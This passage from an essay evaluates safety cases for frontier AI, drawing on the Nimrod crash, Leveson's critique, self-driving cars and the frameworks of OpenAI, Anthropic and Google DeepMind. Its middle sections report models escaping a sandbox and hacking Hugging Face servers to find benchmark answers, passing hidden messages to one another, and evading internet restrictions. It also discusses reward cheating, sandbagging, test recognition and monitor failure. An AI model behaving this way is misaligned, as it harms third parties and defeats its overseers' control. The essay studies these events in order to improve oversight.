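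BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards still marked "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately concealed the scale of the gaps from its customer and gave the impression that it had finished. For many of the open hazards, it had only vaguely recommended further work. QinetiQ approved the work without having read any of the company's reports. The ministry's team, which had not read them carefully, then dealt with the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

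In November 2004, a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have warned everyone involved. But they assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. The engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had taken no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

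Haddon-Cave nevertheless defended the method. He concluded that if the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case had worked with proper skill and care, they would have found the fire risk and XV230 would not have been lost. He advised the ministry to keep using safety cases, but to write them in-house, make them shorter and give a major role to the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. This supports the York view that good practice exists and that the people responsible for the Nimrod failed to follow it.

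It also shows that the outward signs of good practice guarantee little. The Nimrod project had a regulation, a contractor that knew the design, a list of hazards that included the fatal one, and an independent adviser. The failure was not unusual. Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, where a former railway inspector said that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

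The Nimrod safety case also gives some support to the York group's complaint about timing. It reconstructed the reasoning behind an aircraft designed decades earlier, and the York professors whom Haddon-Cave consulted called this kind of exercise counterproductive. An AI company that first thinks about its safety case when training ends is in a similar position, though with more recent records.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

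Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who specialises in system safety, thinks the method itself encourages such failures. She argues in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always construct an argument that a system is safe, whether it is or not. People who set out to prove that a system is safe look for evidence of safety and interpret what they find accordingly, which is confirmation bias. Her solution is to stop basing certification on arguments for safety.

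She wants engineers to search for ways the system could cause harm. Her own technique, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), starts from a map of everything that controls the system, including software, operators and managers, and looks for ways that control could fail. Many accidents happen even though every component works as designed. When analysts applied STPA to an American missile-defence system, they found so many routes to an accidental launch, many of them involving no component failure, that deployment and testing stopped for six months.

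Leveson also cites industries that became safe in other ways. In testimony published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she says the US Navy lost a submarine every two or three years until a sinking in 1963 led it to create a strict programme called SUBSAFE. She contrasts this with a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and little time making it safe. Wilkinson doubts that the comparison applies to oil platforms, because one organisation runs the submarines and they come in only a few classes, so detailed rules can cover them all.

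Some of Leveson's evidence is weaker than her argument. In her slides, she blames the Nimrod crash mainly on the use of safety cases, whereas Haddon-Cave identified seven contributing factors, including poor design, an ageing aircraft and budget cuts. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) suggested that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support her claim. But the data he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the regulations, so it can't show whether the regulations helped.

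The charge of confirmation bias is harder to answer. Hobbs reports research finding that producing a safety case free of it is extremely difficult, or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject the claim that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development, but accept that the risk of bias is real.

Wilkinson's answer is a strong regulator whose job is to challenge what the company has written. On the System Safety Mailing List in 2014, Andrew Rae recalled Leveson's suggestion that regulators who read an argument for safety tend to adopt its author's way of thinking. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld, asked in response why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs do not suffer badly from the same bias. The question is reasonable, since civil aviation is one of Leveson's own examples of a safe industry. In the Nimrod case, though, the independent reviewer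 did not read the reports.

Hawkins would have engineers challenge a safety case as they write it. In his example, the top claim is that an insulin pump is adequately safe for routine use. The hazard log lists three dangers: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The engineers write one claim for each danger. Before they develop any claim further, they look for reasons to doubt what they have written so far.

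Such a reason may be a rebuttal, meaning evidence that the claim is false, such as a record of a failure that the claim rules out. Or it may undercut the argument by casting doubt on whether the evidence supports the claim, even if the claim is true. The engineers deal with these challenges and repeat the process at the next level of detail. Independent reviewers examine the result, but until then the people looking for flaws are the ones who wrote the argument. The procedure should reduce their bias, but they still have an interest in finishing.

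### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Very few researchers have tested whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the empirical evidence weak, even though Habli is one of the York critics who want AI companies to adopt the method. They found that the most substantial earlier study, which NASA published in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews. Accounts of successful projects were little more than detailed anecdotes.

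Most of the available numbers come from the North Sea. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* drew on company data and a survey of the workforce. Oil & Gas Journal reports that the 1995 evaluation put the reduction in average individual risk at about 70%. That estimate was calculated from a sample of figures supplied by the operating companies, and it was too early to measure whether the number of disasters had fallen.

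Energy Voice reports that a study of leak records, led by University of Aberdeen academics, found that oil and gas leaks fell by an average of 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, after allowing for the age and type of installation. That compounds to a fall of about 40%. The researchers attributed the decline to the safety case regime, but their data began three years after the 1992 regulations. Without a comparison from before then, or from similar installations outside the regime, it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from that of better equipment or the other reforms that followed Piper Alpha.

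There is better support for a more modest benefit. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good evidence that the offshore regulations had improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before writing the safety case. Opinions were mixed on whether it improved safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

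Better evidence would be hard to get. Major accidents are rare, companies keep their safety cases confidential, and no manager will pay to assure the same system twice for an experiment. Data on minor injuries can't replace data on major accidents, because minor injuries do not track the risk of a disaster. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also point out that a safety case uses money and effort that could have gone into other safety work, so it should be judged by whether it does more good than the alternatives.

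They sketch a study that might answer it for aircraft software, comparing a full safety case with a detailed hazard log and with the documents that an existing software standard requires. Researchers would count safety incidents caused by software over five years. They suggest that a more rigorous argument could plausibly make little difference to a conventional braking system but reduce incidents in a system that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. If so, safety cases would help most with unfamiliar technology, which would be encouraging for AI.

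Calculating how much confidence a safety case deserves does not fill the gap. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) knew of little evidence that any proposed technique would give trustworthy results in practice. The inventors of a technique usually offered a single example in which its answer looked plausible.

Experience in other industries gives AI companies good reason to expect that writing a safety case will uncover hazards, but much weaker reason to expect that it will lead to fewer catastrophes. Safety engineers' confidence that it will is based largely on professional judgment.

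### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the nearest precedent, because they depend on machine-learned software whose decisions engineers cannot fully explain. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, calls for a safety case that covers the whole life of the vehicle. The case must address how the car perceives its surroundings, how the developer trained and tested the software, how other road users might behave, and what happens when a component fails. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes for developers to consider, but it does not prescribe particular road tests or set a required level of safety. It also calls for independent assessment and for measurements on the road that would reveal when a claim in the case is no longer true.

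Some companies have published outlines of their safety cases. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, released a framework in 2021 with the top claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The framework breaks this down into claims that the vehicle drives proficiently, fails safely, continues to improve and withstands misuse, and that the company is trustworthy. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, described its approach in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. Outsiders can inspect the reasoning in these documents, but much of the supporting evidence is private.

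These companies have several advantages over a frontier AI developer. A driverless car has one task, and its developer can confine it to certain streets, speeds and weather. If the car meets something it can't handle, it can usually pull over. Human drivers provide an accepted baseline, and ordinary driving steadily produces evidence. In 2025, Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found far fewer crashes that caused injuries. Even that distance was too short to establish whether fatal crashes were also rarer, since human drivers in the United States have roughly one for every 100 million miles.

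Pulling over can itself be dangerous. In October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to reach the side of the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Cruise could study the accident, and the regulator could take the cars off the road before the same fault hurt anyone else.

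A frontier developer may not get a second chance if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. It also has no obvious human baseline for thousands of copies of a model working inside its own computer systems, and no equivalent of a mile driven as a unit for measuring failure rates. The developer also has to show that good behaviour in tests will continue outside them, because a model, unlike a car, could recognise a test and behave better during it.

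## The view that the method can be built while it is used

The developers of frontier models do not claim to have a finished method for writing safety cases. They publish imperfect written arguments and keep revising them, and they believe they will learn more this way than by waiting for a finished science.

### The argument for starting early

In a December 2024 essay, Karnofsky discussed "if-then commitments", in which a company promises certain protections if its models reach certain capabilities. He compared them to a minimum viable product, the software industry's term for a first version just good enough for people to use it and find its faults.

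Other industries know much more than AI developers do about what can go wrong. Nuclear plant analysts estimate the probability of a limited set of accidents, those that damage the reactor core and release radioactivity. Drug regulators measure effects they define before a trial begins. To judge whether a model might help someone build a biological weapon, a developer would need to know which steps it could speed up, for which weapons, and for what kind of person. In 2024 the models that people worried about did not exist yet, so there were no incidents to study and no failure rates to measure. Karnofsky thought solid answers might come only after dangerous systems existed, and that mature risk management could take decades.

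Some people concluded that AI development should wait until then, and others concluded that regulation should wait. Karnofsky thought neither was realistic, given how long the wait might be. He proposed that companies develop risk management the way they develop products, by trying something, noticing what is wrong with it and improving it.

Written arguments have an advantage here over private judgment because events can prove them wrong. If a developer writes that a sandbox will contain a model and the model gets out, anyone can see which claim failed and what else depended on it. Early practices can also influence the law. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the reasons for Anthropic's latest policy, describes the hope that regulators would treat voluntary practices as a minimum if political will was strong, though those practices might be the best anyone could get if it was weak.

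OpenAI takes a similar view of safety in general. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* prefers incremental steps and continuous testing to working backwards from "hypothetical end states". It also cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones. This seriously limits learning by iteration, which works only if one generation's failures resemble the next's and are mild enough for people to recover from.

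David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, left the company after three and a half years because he thought it was moving too fast. In an essay in The Atlantic, he criticised the optimistic assumption that developers can sort out problems as they appear, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

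Despite this criticism, Karnofsky's argument still supports writing safety cases early, because a developer may learn as much from a case that fails to convince anyone as from one that succeeds. It gives much weaker support for approving a dangerous model on the basis of such a case, since early cases are the most likely to contain mistakes.

### Telling a method from a label

Karnofsky expected critics to complain that early frameworks lacked rigour. He suggested they look instead at how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether the companies list the main open questions and eventually resolve them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes the approach he advised against, and assesses 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Strictness is justified because, according to the study, new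 laws increasingly build these frameworks into reporting requirements, so a vague promise may become the standard that a regulator enforces.

Karnofsky's test is fairer to a young method, but a company could pass it by revising its framework often and lowering its standards each time. It therefore matters whether the company makes each revision because it has learned something about the risk. It also matters whether the company states a conclusion that could turn out to be false, such as "This model will not escape from this cluster", rather than a promise to take safety seriously, which is compatible with almost anything that happens.

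### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, escaped their testing environment and broke into Hugging Face's production servers. They were looking for the answers to a benchmark called ExploitGym, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The models had been leaving each other messages since May, and OpenAI reported in August that it had inadvertently trained them to cheat and to communicate with each other.

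A safety case for those tests would have rested on several claims that proved false. The sandbox did not contain the models, and their training had made them less trustworthy. The models were also sharing information, so the simplest risk calculations, which treat escape attempts as independent, would not have applied.

OpenAI had also misjudged which work needed monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered riskiest, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. After the incident, OpenAI required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.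 By November, OpenAI had concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

This is a good example of how iteration is supposed to work, since OpenAI found a specific mistake and corrected it within weeks. But OpenAI found the mistake only because of an intrusion into another company's servers.

Some of these corrections became a general proposal in the guidelines of September 28. OpenAI said that rigorous safety cases are hard to write for AI because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". A more capable model may behave in ways its predecessor did not, so a developer can't simply reuse the evidence from the last case. OpenAI therefore called safety cases an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

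#### The technical safeguards

The first group of safeguards aims to keep training from rewarding bad behaviour. Developers should use AI agents and human reviewers to find tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and adjust the automated graders to penalise the cheating. The Indian Express adds that developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds that block a run. They should also hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the graders, since a model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to disguise it.

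To test containment, developers should use partly trained versions of the frontier model to attack their own sandboxes, after checking that doing so is safe. They should attack every service the model could reach in the same way, even a cache of web pages. They should also keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter, so that investigators can rely on them.

The monitoring system should catch as many cases of misbehaviour as possible, even if it also raises false alarms. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed Chinese-language account of OpenAI's guidelines, Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) specifies that the system should catch the known types of misaligned behaviour. The training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

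On September 20, eight days before the guidelines appeared, a model in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. Tom's Hardware reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic "kill switch" failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. A rule about unanswered alerts would not have helped, because a person had acknowledged this one. A safety case that relies on automatic pausing therefore needs tests of the switch itself and an argument that people could stop the run in time if it failed.

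#### The operational guidelines

OpenAI's operational guidelines are closer to established safety engineering. Once the training team has written its safety case, a colleague looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which includes a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case. Bu lists these as the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

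The leaders in charge of a run are also accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and the company should consider this in their performance reviews. This resembles the named "risk owner" that Feakins and colleagues ask for. The dissent report partly serves the purpose of the "risk case" that Clymer and colleagues propose, although they would have outside experts write the risk case.

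Under the guidelines, developers should also have a plan to pause every affected run as soon as they discover something that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, another Chinese account, reports that they should be able to trace what a misaligned model has been used for. If the model has generated training data or graded other models, its faults may have spread, and the developer would need to undo the effects.

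#### Investigating incidents

After a serious incident, researchers should look for its cause in the training process. They might remove one training ingredient at a time to see whether the bad behaviour disappears, or have the model repeat part of a task to see how often it goes wrong. Employees should be able to request the original records. The company should notify any affected outsiders as soon as possible and, when the investigation ends, publish its findings and the changes it has made.

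OpenAI had not always met this standard. It took 84 days to tell Services Australia, a government agency, that OpenAI's agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company as admitting that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Under a separate disclosure framework from the same month, any employee can flag an incident and ask for it to be published, and technical staff decide whether to publish it.

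These investigations matter to the iterative view because they supply the lessons for the next safety case. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi would count it as an incident as soon as a model intends or attempts something harmful, even if a safeguard stops the model or it gives up. A company that investigates only successful attempts would learn about a dangerous tendency later than it needed to.

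#### What the guidelines leave out

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, which is a sensible place to start because it can teach a model to cheat. But the models that attacked Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time, so a safety case limited to a training run would not have covered the attack itself. Some of the safeguards extend further. For example, the tamper-proof records should include evaluations and internal use. The guidelines don't cover pretraining either, although Feakins and colleagues want developers to consider hazards when choosing pretraining data.

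A larger problem is that most of the guidelines form a checklist of good practices, which is not in itself a safety case. thezvi calls the full version a good aspirational list but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of known dangers. The Hugging Face attack supports this worry, because OpenAI's list of its riskiest work turned out to be incomplete.

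#### From aspiration to process

In September, OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration. Seven weeks later, in November, it listed them among the processes it had introduced. The two statements are compatible if the company now writes early versions and still regards rigorous ones as a distant goal. But a reader who saw only the November statement might well assume that OpenAI had already reached that goal.

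OpenAI now asks at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. That question could be the basis of a top claim, but the company would have to say how much risk "sufficient" allows. Its formal policy has the same gap, since the April 2025 version of the *Preparedness Framework* promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". In August 2026, OpenAI said it would develop this framework to bring together its safeguards for training and deployment.

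OpenAI has published the guidelines, descriptions of its safeguards and reports of incidents, but apparently not a complete safety case for any training run. The closest thing to an outline comes from its agreement with Apollo Research, one of four outside assessors whose work OpenAI says will complement "our safety cases". thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will examine:

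- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
- Strong evaluations and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

Each of these claims could turn out to be false, as one would expect of a method still being built. They still need an argument connecting them to the risk of catastrophe, and the first two are hard to establish if models can recognise when they are being tested. On the evidence so far, OpenAI has revised its practices in response to real failures, but outsiders can't yet tell whether the documents it calls safety cases contain the argument the name implies.

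### Anthropic's change of wording

Anthropic's earlier policy called for an "affirmative case", which would have been a safety case under another name. The company had to write one once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, a threshold called AI R&D-4.

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder, and more subjective than it would like, so it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy with version 3.0.

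Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has separate columns for what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends for the industry as a whole. Under the industry recommendations, developers of AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets should make a "strong argument" that these systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

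This would make a reasonable top claim, and the policy then describes how the argument should develop. At first it may be fairly simple and rely mostly on the models' inability to do much harm. As that becomes harder to defend, the developer will probably need restrictions on what models can change, monitoring, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people. Eventually AI systems may do much of the research behind the risk assessment, and the developer should then consider that those systems may have manipulated the evidence. This account of what a safety case must show is more precise than the clause it replaced.

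Anthropic does not unconditionally commit to meeting this standard. It plans to describe its models' capabilities and tendencies, its monitoring and the overall level of risk in periodic risk reports. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the industry standard for the risk of sabotage and the risk that models help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It states no such expectation for the risk that models help make novel weapons, where it plans protections at least as strong as its current ones but recommends that the industry's be strong enough to withstand well-resourced attackers.

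Anthropic's earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The company says it separated the columns because the world might end up less safe if it paused to do this while less careful companies carried on. The risk reports therefore consider whether the benefits of training or deploying a model justify the risks. A finding that they do is different from the conclusion of a safety case, because a company could decide that a model's benefits justified its risks even if the risks were far above what any regulator would tolerate.

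In GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers welcome the change's added transparency and would rather a company be honest about its constraints than keep commitments it won't follow. But they caution that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi is harsher. He objects that Anthropic promises a good argument and also decides "what is a good argument", and that the policy sets no condition that a model must meet before release. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem. It says that developers may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment, and it recommends that third parties judge the arguments.

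#### What the revisions show

Anthropic easily passes the first part of Karnofsky's test. It issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in less than five months. Some of the revisions clearly came from using the policy. In 2024, for example, the company found that it couldn't confidently predict how much more capable a sixfold increase in scale would make its models, although the policy had called for a safety margin of that size. In 2026, after readers pointed out that a threshold about doubling the rate of AI progress was ambiguous, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity.

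Other revisions made the policy easier to comply with. When Anthropic completed a round of evaluations three days late in 2024, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. In May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that one of its security standards had to address. The main change in version 3 came from an argument about competition rather than a discovery about how to make models safe. Anthropic (2026) may be right that it learned a great deal from more than two years of using the policy, but part of what it learned was which promises it was willing to keep.

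The company's safety roadmap provides better evidence of progress because it sets goals with dates. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties it had run on its biological-weapons safeguards. This helps to show whether the red team in a safeguards argument is as good as the likely attackers. However, even hundreds of bounty hunters are a weaker opponent than a hostile state, and Anthropic assessed its own result.

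OpenAI now uses the term "safety case" but publishes little of the argument. Anthropic has committed itself to less, having dropped its promise of an affirmative case, but it publishes far more of its reasoning. Its *Risk Report* (2026) for August contains eight numbered claims about misalignment, which outsiders can check and criticise. This makes Anthropic's work easier to recognise as a method being built.

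### Google DeepMind's safety-case reviews

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024 as an exploratory document that it expected to change. Karnofsky used it as an example of releasing early and iterating. *All the lab's AI safety plans* reports that, under the framework as of 2025, corporate bodies such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council would review and approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold.

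Google DeepMind announced the third version of its framework in September 2025, giving safety cases a more definite role than they had in 2024. When a model reaches a critical capability level, meaning it could cause severe harm without further protection, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The case must show that the company has reduced the risks to a manageable level. The company also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research, so the framework now covers two of the three decisions that need separate top claims.

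This ties the term to a particular decision more firmly than Anthropic's policy does, and the wider scope improves on the 2024 version. But "manageable" is no more exact than OpenAI's "sufficiently", and an internal council can interpret it as strictly or as loosely as it likes. Google DeepMind could show that the reviews are more than a formality by publishing a case that its reviewers rejected, along with their reasons and the changes that followed.

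## The objection that writing a case assumes a known way to make the risk acceptable

When Google DeepMind's reviewers ask whether a model's risks are manageable, or OpenAI's leaders ask whether its protections are sufficient, they assume that some set of protections would justify a yes. A lift engineer can assume this because strong ropes and reliable brakes exist, and the safety case only has to show that this lift has them. Some critics deny that anything comparable exists for an AI model capable enough to cause a catastrophe. In their view, a company that tells an employee to write the safety case has assumed a solution that nobody has found.

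### Westover: no compelling case, even in theory

Westover writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and proposes AI policies. In his essay, he opposes safety-case-based pacing, a rule under which a company must stop until outside reviewers find its safety case convincing. One of his reasons is that nobody knows, "even in theory", what argument would convincingly show that a dangerously capable model is safe.

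Those last words make Westover's claim a strong one, because they imply that even a company with unlimited staff and patient investors wouldn't know what to write in the middle of the tree, between the test results at the bottom and "no unacceptable risk" at the top. Money could solve the problem if the tests were merely too few or too hurried.

Westover imagines a "magic box" that correctly answers whether a given deployment would cause direct harm, and he expects real risk assessment to fall far short of it. He worries that an assessment may find no strong evidence of danger even when the danger is high. Reviewers would then have to rely on unprincipled judgments, and their decisions would be confusing and controversial. He still thinks risk assessment matters for deciding how fast AI should advance, and he wants researchers to develop a proper science of it while governments restrict AI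 progress.

### Long: engineering steps that become scientific questions

Long, a doctoral student in the same York safety engineering community as Feakins and Habli, comes to a similar conclusion. He argues that it isn't clear how to apply safety engineers' methods to advanced AI, or whether they work there, because anyone who tries immediately runs into unsolved scientific problems. He says these are the problems of agent foundations, a field that studies what an agent is, what it means for an agent to have goals, and how it can reason about a world that contains it.

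Long describes assurance as starting with apparently simple decisions about what the system is, where it will operate, what use to consider and what counts as harm. The attack on Hugging Face shows how hard these decisions can be when the system is a capable AI.

To draw the system boundary, an engineer has to know what the system is. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks what "the agent" was in the Hugging Face attack. It might have been the model's weights, one running copy, a copy together with its memory and tools, or the whole group of copies. The copies had turned an internal package manager, a service that supplies software libraries, into a message board where they pooled discoveries across runs that should have been independent. The answer affects whether the developer needs to retrain the model, to address the weights, or close the message board, to address the group.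 An engineer who had drawn the boundary around a single run would have treated the package manager as outside the system.

The engineer then states the conditions in which the system will operate, which Long calls the operational design domain. The developer of a driverless taxi can list the permitted streets and weather, and the taxi cannot change either. The models in the Hugging Face attack, however, started without internet access and obtained it themselves. A safety case that covered only an isolated network would have stopped applying because of what the models did.

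*Embedded Agency*, an earlier work in agent foundations, deals with the theory behind this difficulty. As *Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* explains, it examines how classical ideas about rational agents fail when the agent is part of the environment it reasons about. It contrasts such agents with AIXI, an idealised agent that stands outside its world, as a player sits outside a video game. A system boundary is harder to draw for a real AI system than for AIXI, since the real system runs on computers that it may be able to alter.

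Confining the case to intended use would not have helped either, because nobody misused these models. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, and they attacked another company to find the answers. Long notes that definitions of harm vary. An injury in a lift is easy to recognise, but if a model falsifies a research result, the harm may be that a later system is slightly less safe than its developers believe.

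Some of these difficulties have ordinary engineering solutions. In its September guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to attack every service a model can reach, which in effect widens the boundary and doesn't require a theory of agency. Long's argument is strongest where no list of services, channels or conditions could be complete, because a capable system may find one that its designers overlooked.

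### The objection in full

The two critics' arguments, combined with the four kinds of reason that Clymer and colleagues give for why a catastrophe will not happen, make up the following argument:

1. A safety case is sound only if its argument and evidence justify the conclusion that the risk is acceptable.
2. To justify that conclusion, the developer must show that the model could not cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would not try, or that trustworthy AI advisers can vouch for it.
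3. A model capable enough to be dangerous could cause a catastrophe, so the developer cannot argue from inability.
4. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to establish any of the other three reasons for such a model with enough confidence.
5. Therefore, nobody can at present write a sound safety case for such a model.

Critics sometimes go on to make two claims that don't follow from the argument above. The first is that attempting a safety case is pointless, which also requires the premise that an unfinished case has no value. The second is that the people a company hires to write a case will conclude, on unsound grounds, that the risk is acceptable. That prediction depends on how people behave under pressure.

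The fourth premise concerns what people can show about a model's safety, which may differ from how safe the model is. Someone might think a model has an 80% chance of being harmless but have no way to find out whether it is, and a safety case has to do more than report that estimate.

### Whether anyone can write a sound case today

Some well-placed people support the fourth premise. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, and none of the proposed fixes is reliable yet. Christiano sits on the OpenAI committee that governs safety and security across the company, though he was speaking only for himself. His main job is leading a research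 centre that is working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's methods fail completely.

Other industries may also help less here than their record suggests, because their best-established methods deal with accidents, such as a lift failing from rust. A person trying to misuse a model will look for the weakest part of the design, and the model might too. Safety engineers have done only some experimental work on adapting safety cases to deliberate attack.

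Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more optimistic. He wrote in a November 2026 essay that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". The blogger thezvi replies, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, though thezvi accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice. Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, he does not believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI systems.

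Amodei believes that it is possible to build AI safely. Even if he is right, this does not refute the objection, because a safety case has to show that a developer has built a particular model safely.

#### The reply from inability

One reply is that an inability argument doesn't require a solution to alignment. If a model cannot plan a biological attack, the safety case for that risk doesn't have to establish the model's goals, even if the same model is already capable of dangerous hacking.

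The objectors can answer that they meant models capable enough to be dangerous, and that inability arguments for those models become fewer and weaker. Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* considers a model that has triggered tests for sabotage abilities. Its developers can no longer rule out that it could deliberately fail a capability test or undermine monitoring. They might have circumstantial evidence that it isn't deceptive, but they can't simply argue that it lacks the ability to do these things. This also weakens their other inability arguments, because the evidence for those consists largely of tests that the model failed, and it may have failed them deliberately.

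#### The reply from narrow scope

A developer can also make a smaller claim. Suppose a company wants to use a dangerous model only to prove mathematical theorems. It runs the model on an isolated machine, and a simple program checks every output and discards anything that is not a valid proof, so the company does not have to trust the model. The company still has to show that the machine is isolated and that nobody can smuggle anything harmful out inside a valid proof, but engineers can at least investigate both questions.

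*Embedded Agency as a lens on LLM systems* expresses doubt that anyone can provide strong assurances for a system not designed for formal verification (mathematical proof that it behaves as specified). Formal verification is a stricter standard than safety cases have to meet in other industries, where engineers rely on tests, operating records and judgment as well as proof. In the theorem-proving example, only the checker would need formal verification.

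The objectors' better answer is that companies want frontier models to write production code, use the internet and help design the next model. Each of these uses removes some of the isolation that made the narrow claim defensible. OpenAI's models also got out of an environment meant to isolate them.

The claim that nobody can write a sound safety case today is therefore too broad if it covers every use of a dangerous model. It is well supported for the most commercially important uses, and neither Amodei nor OpenAI has published an argument that refutes it for those uses.

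### Debate as a way to supply the missing step

Some researchers have tried to work out what the missing argument would look like. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The paper sketches a trustworthiness argument, which aims to show that the agent will be honest even though it could do serious harm.

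Training an honest research agent is difficult because its work may become too complicated for people to check. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. If people reward whatever looks good to them, the agent may learn to produce work that looks good but is wrong.

In a debate, one AI system defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge decides who argued better. Suppose the first system reports that a new training method makes models safer, and its opponent points out that the report omits 12 failed experiments. The judge might not be able to assess the whole study, but can open the records and count the experiments. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, rewarding a system for winning debates should teach it to tell the truth.

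The sketch rests on four claims, and there are reasons to doubt each of them.

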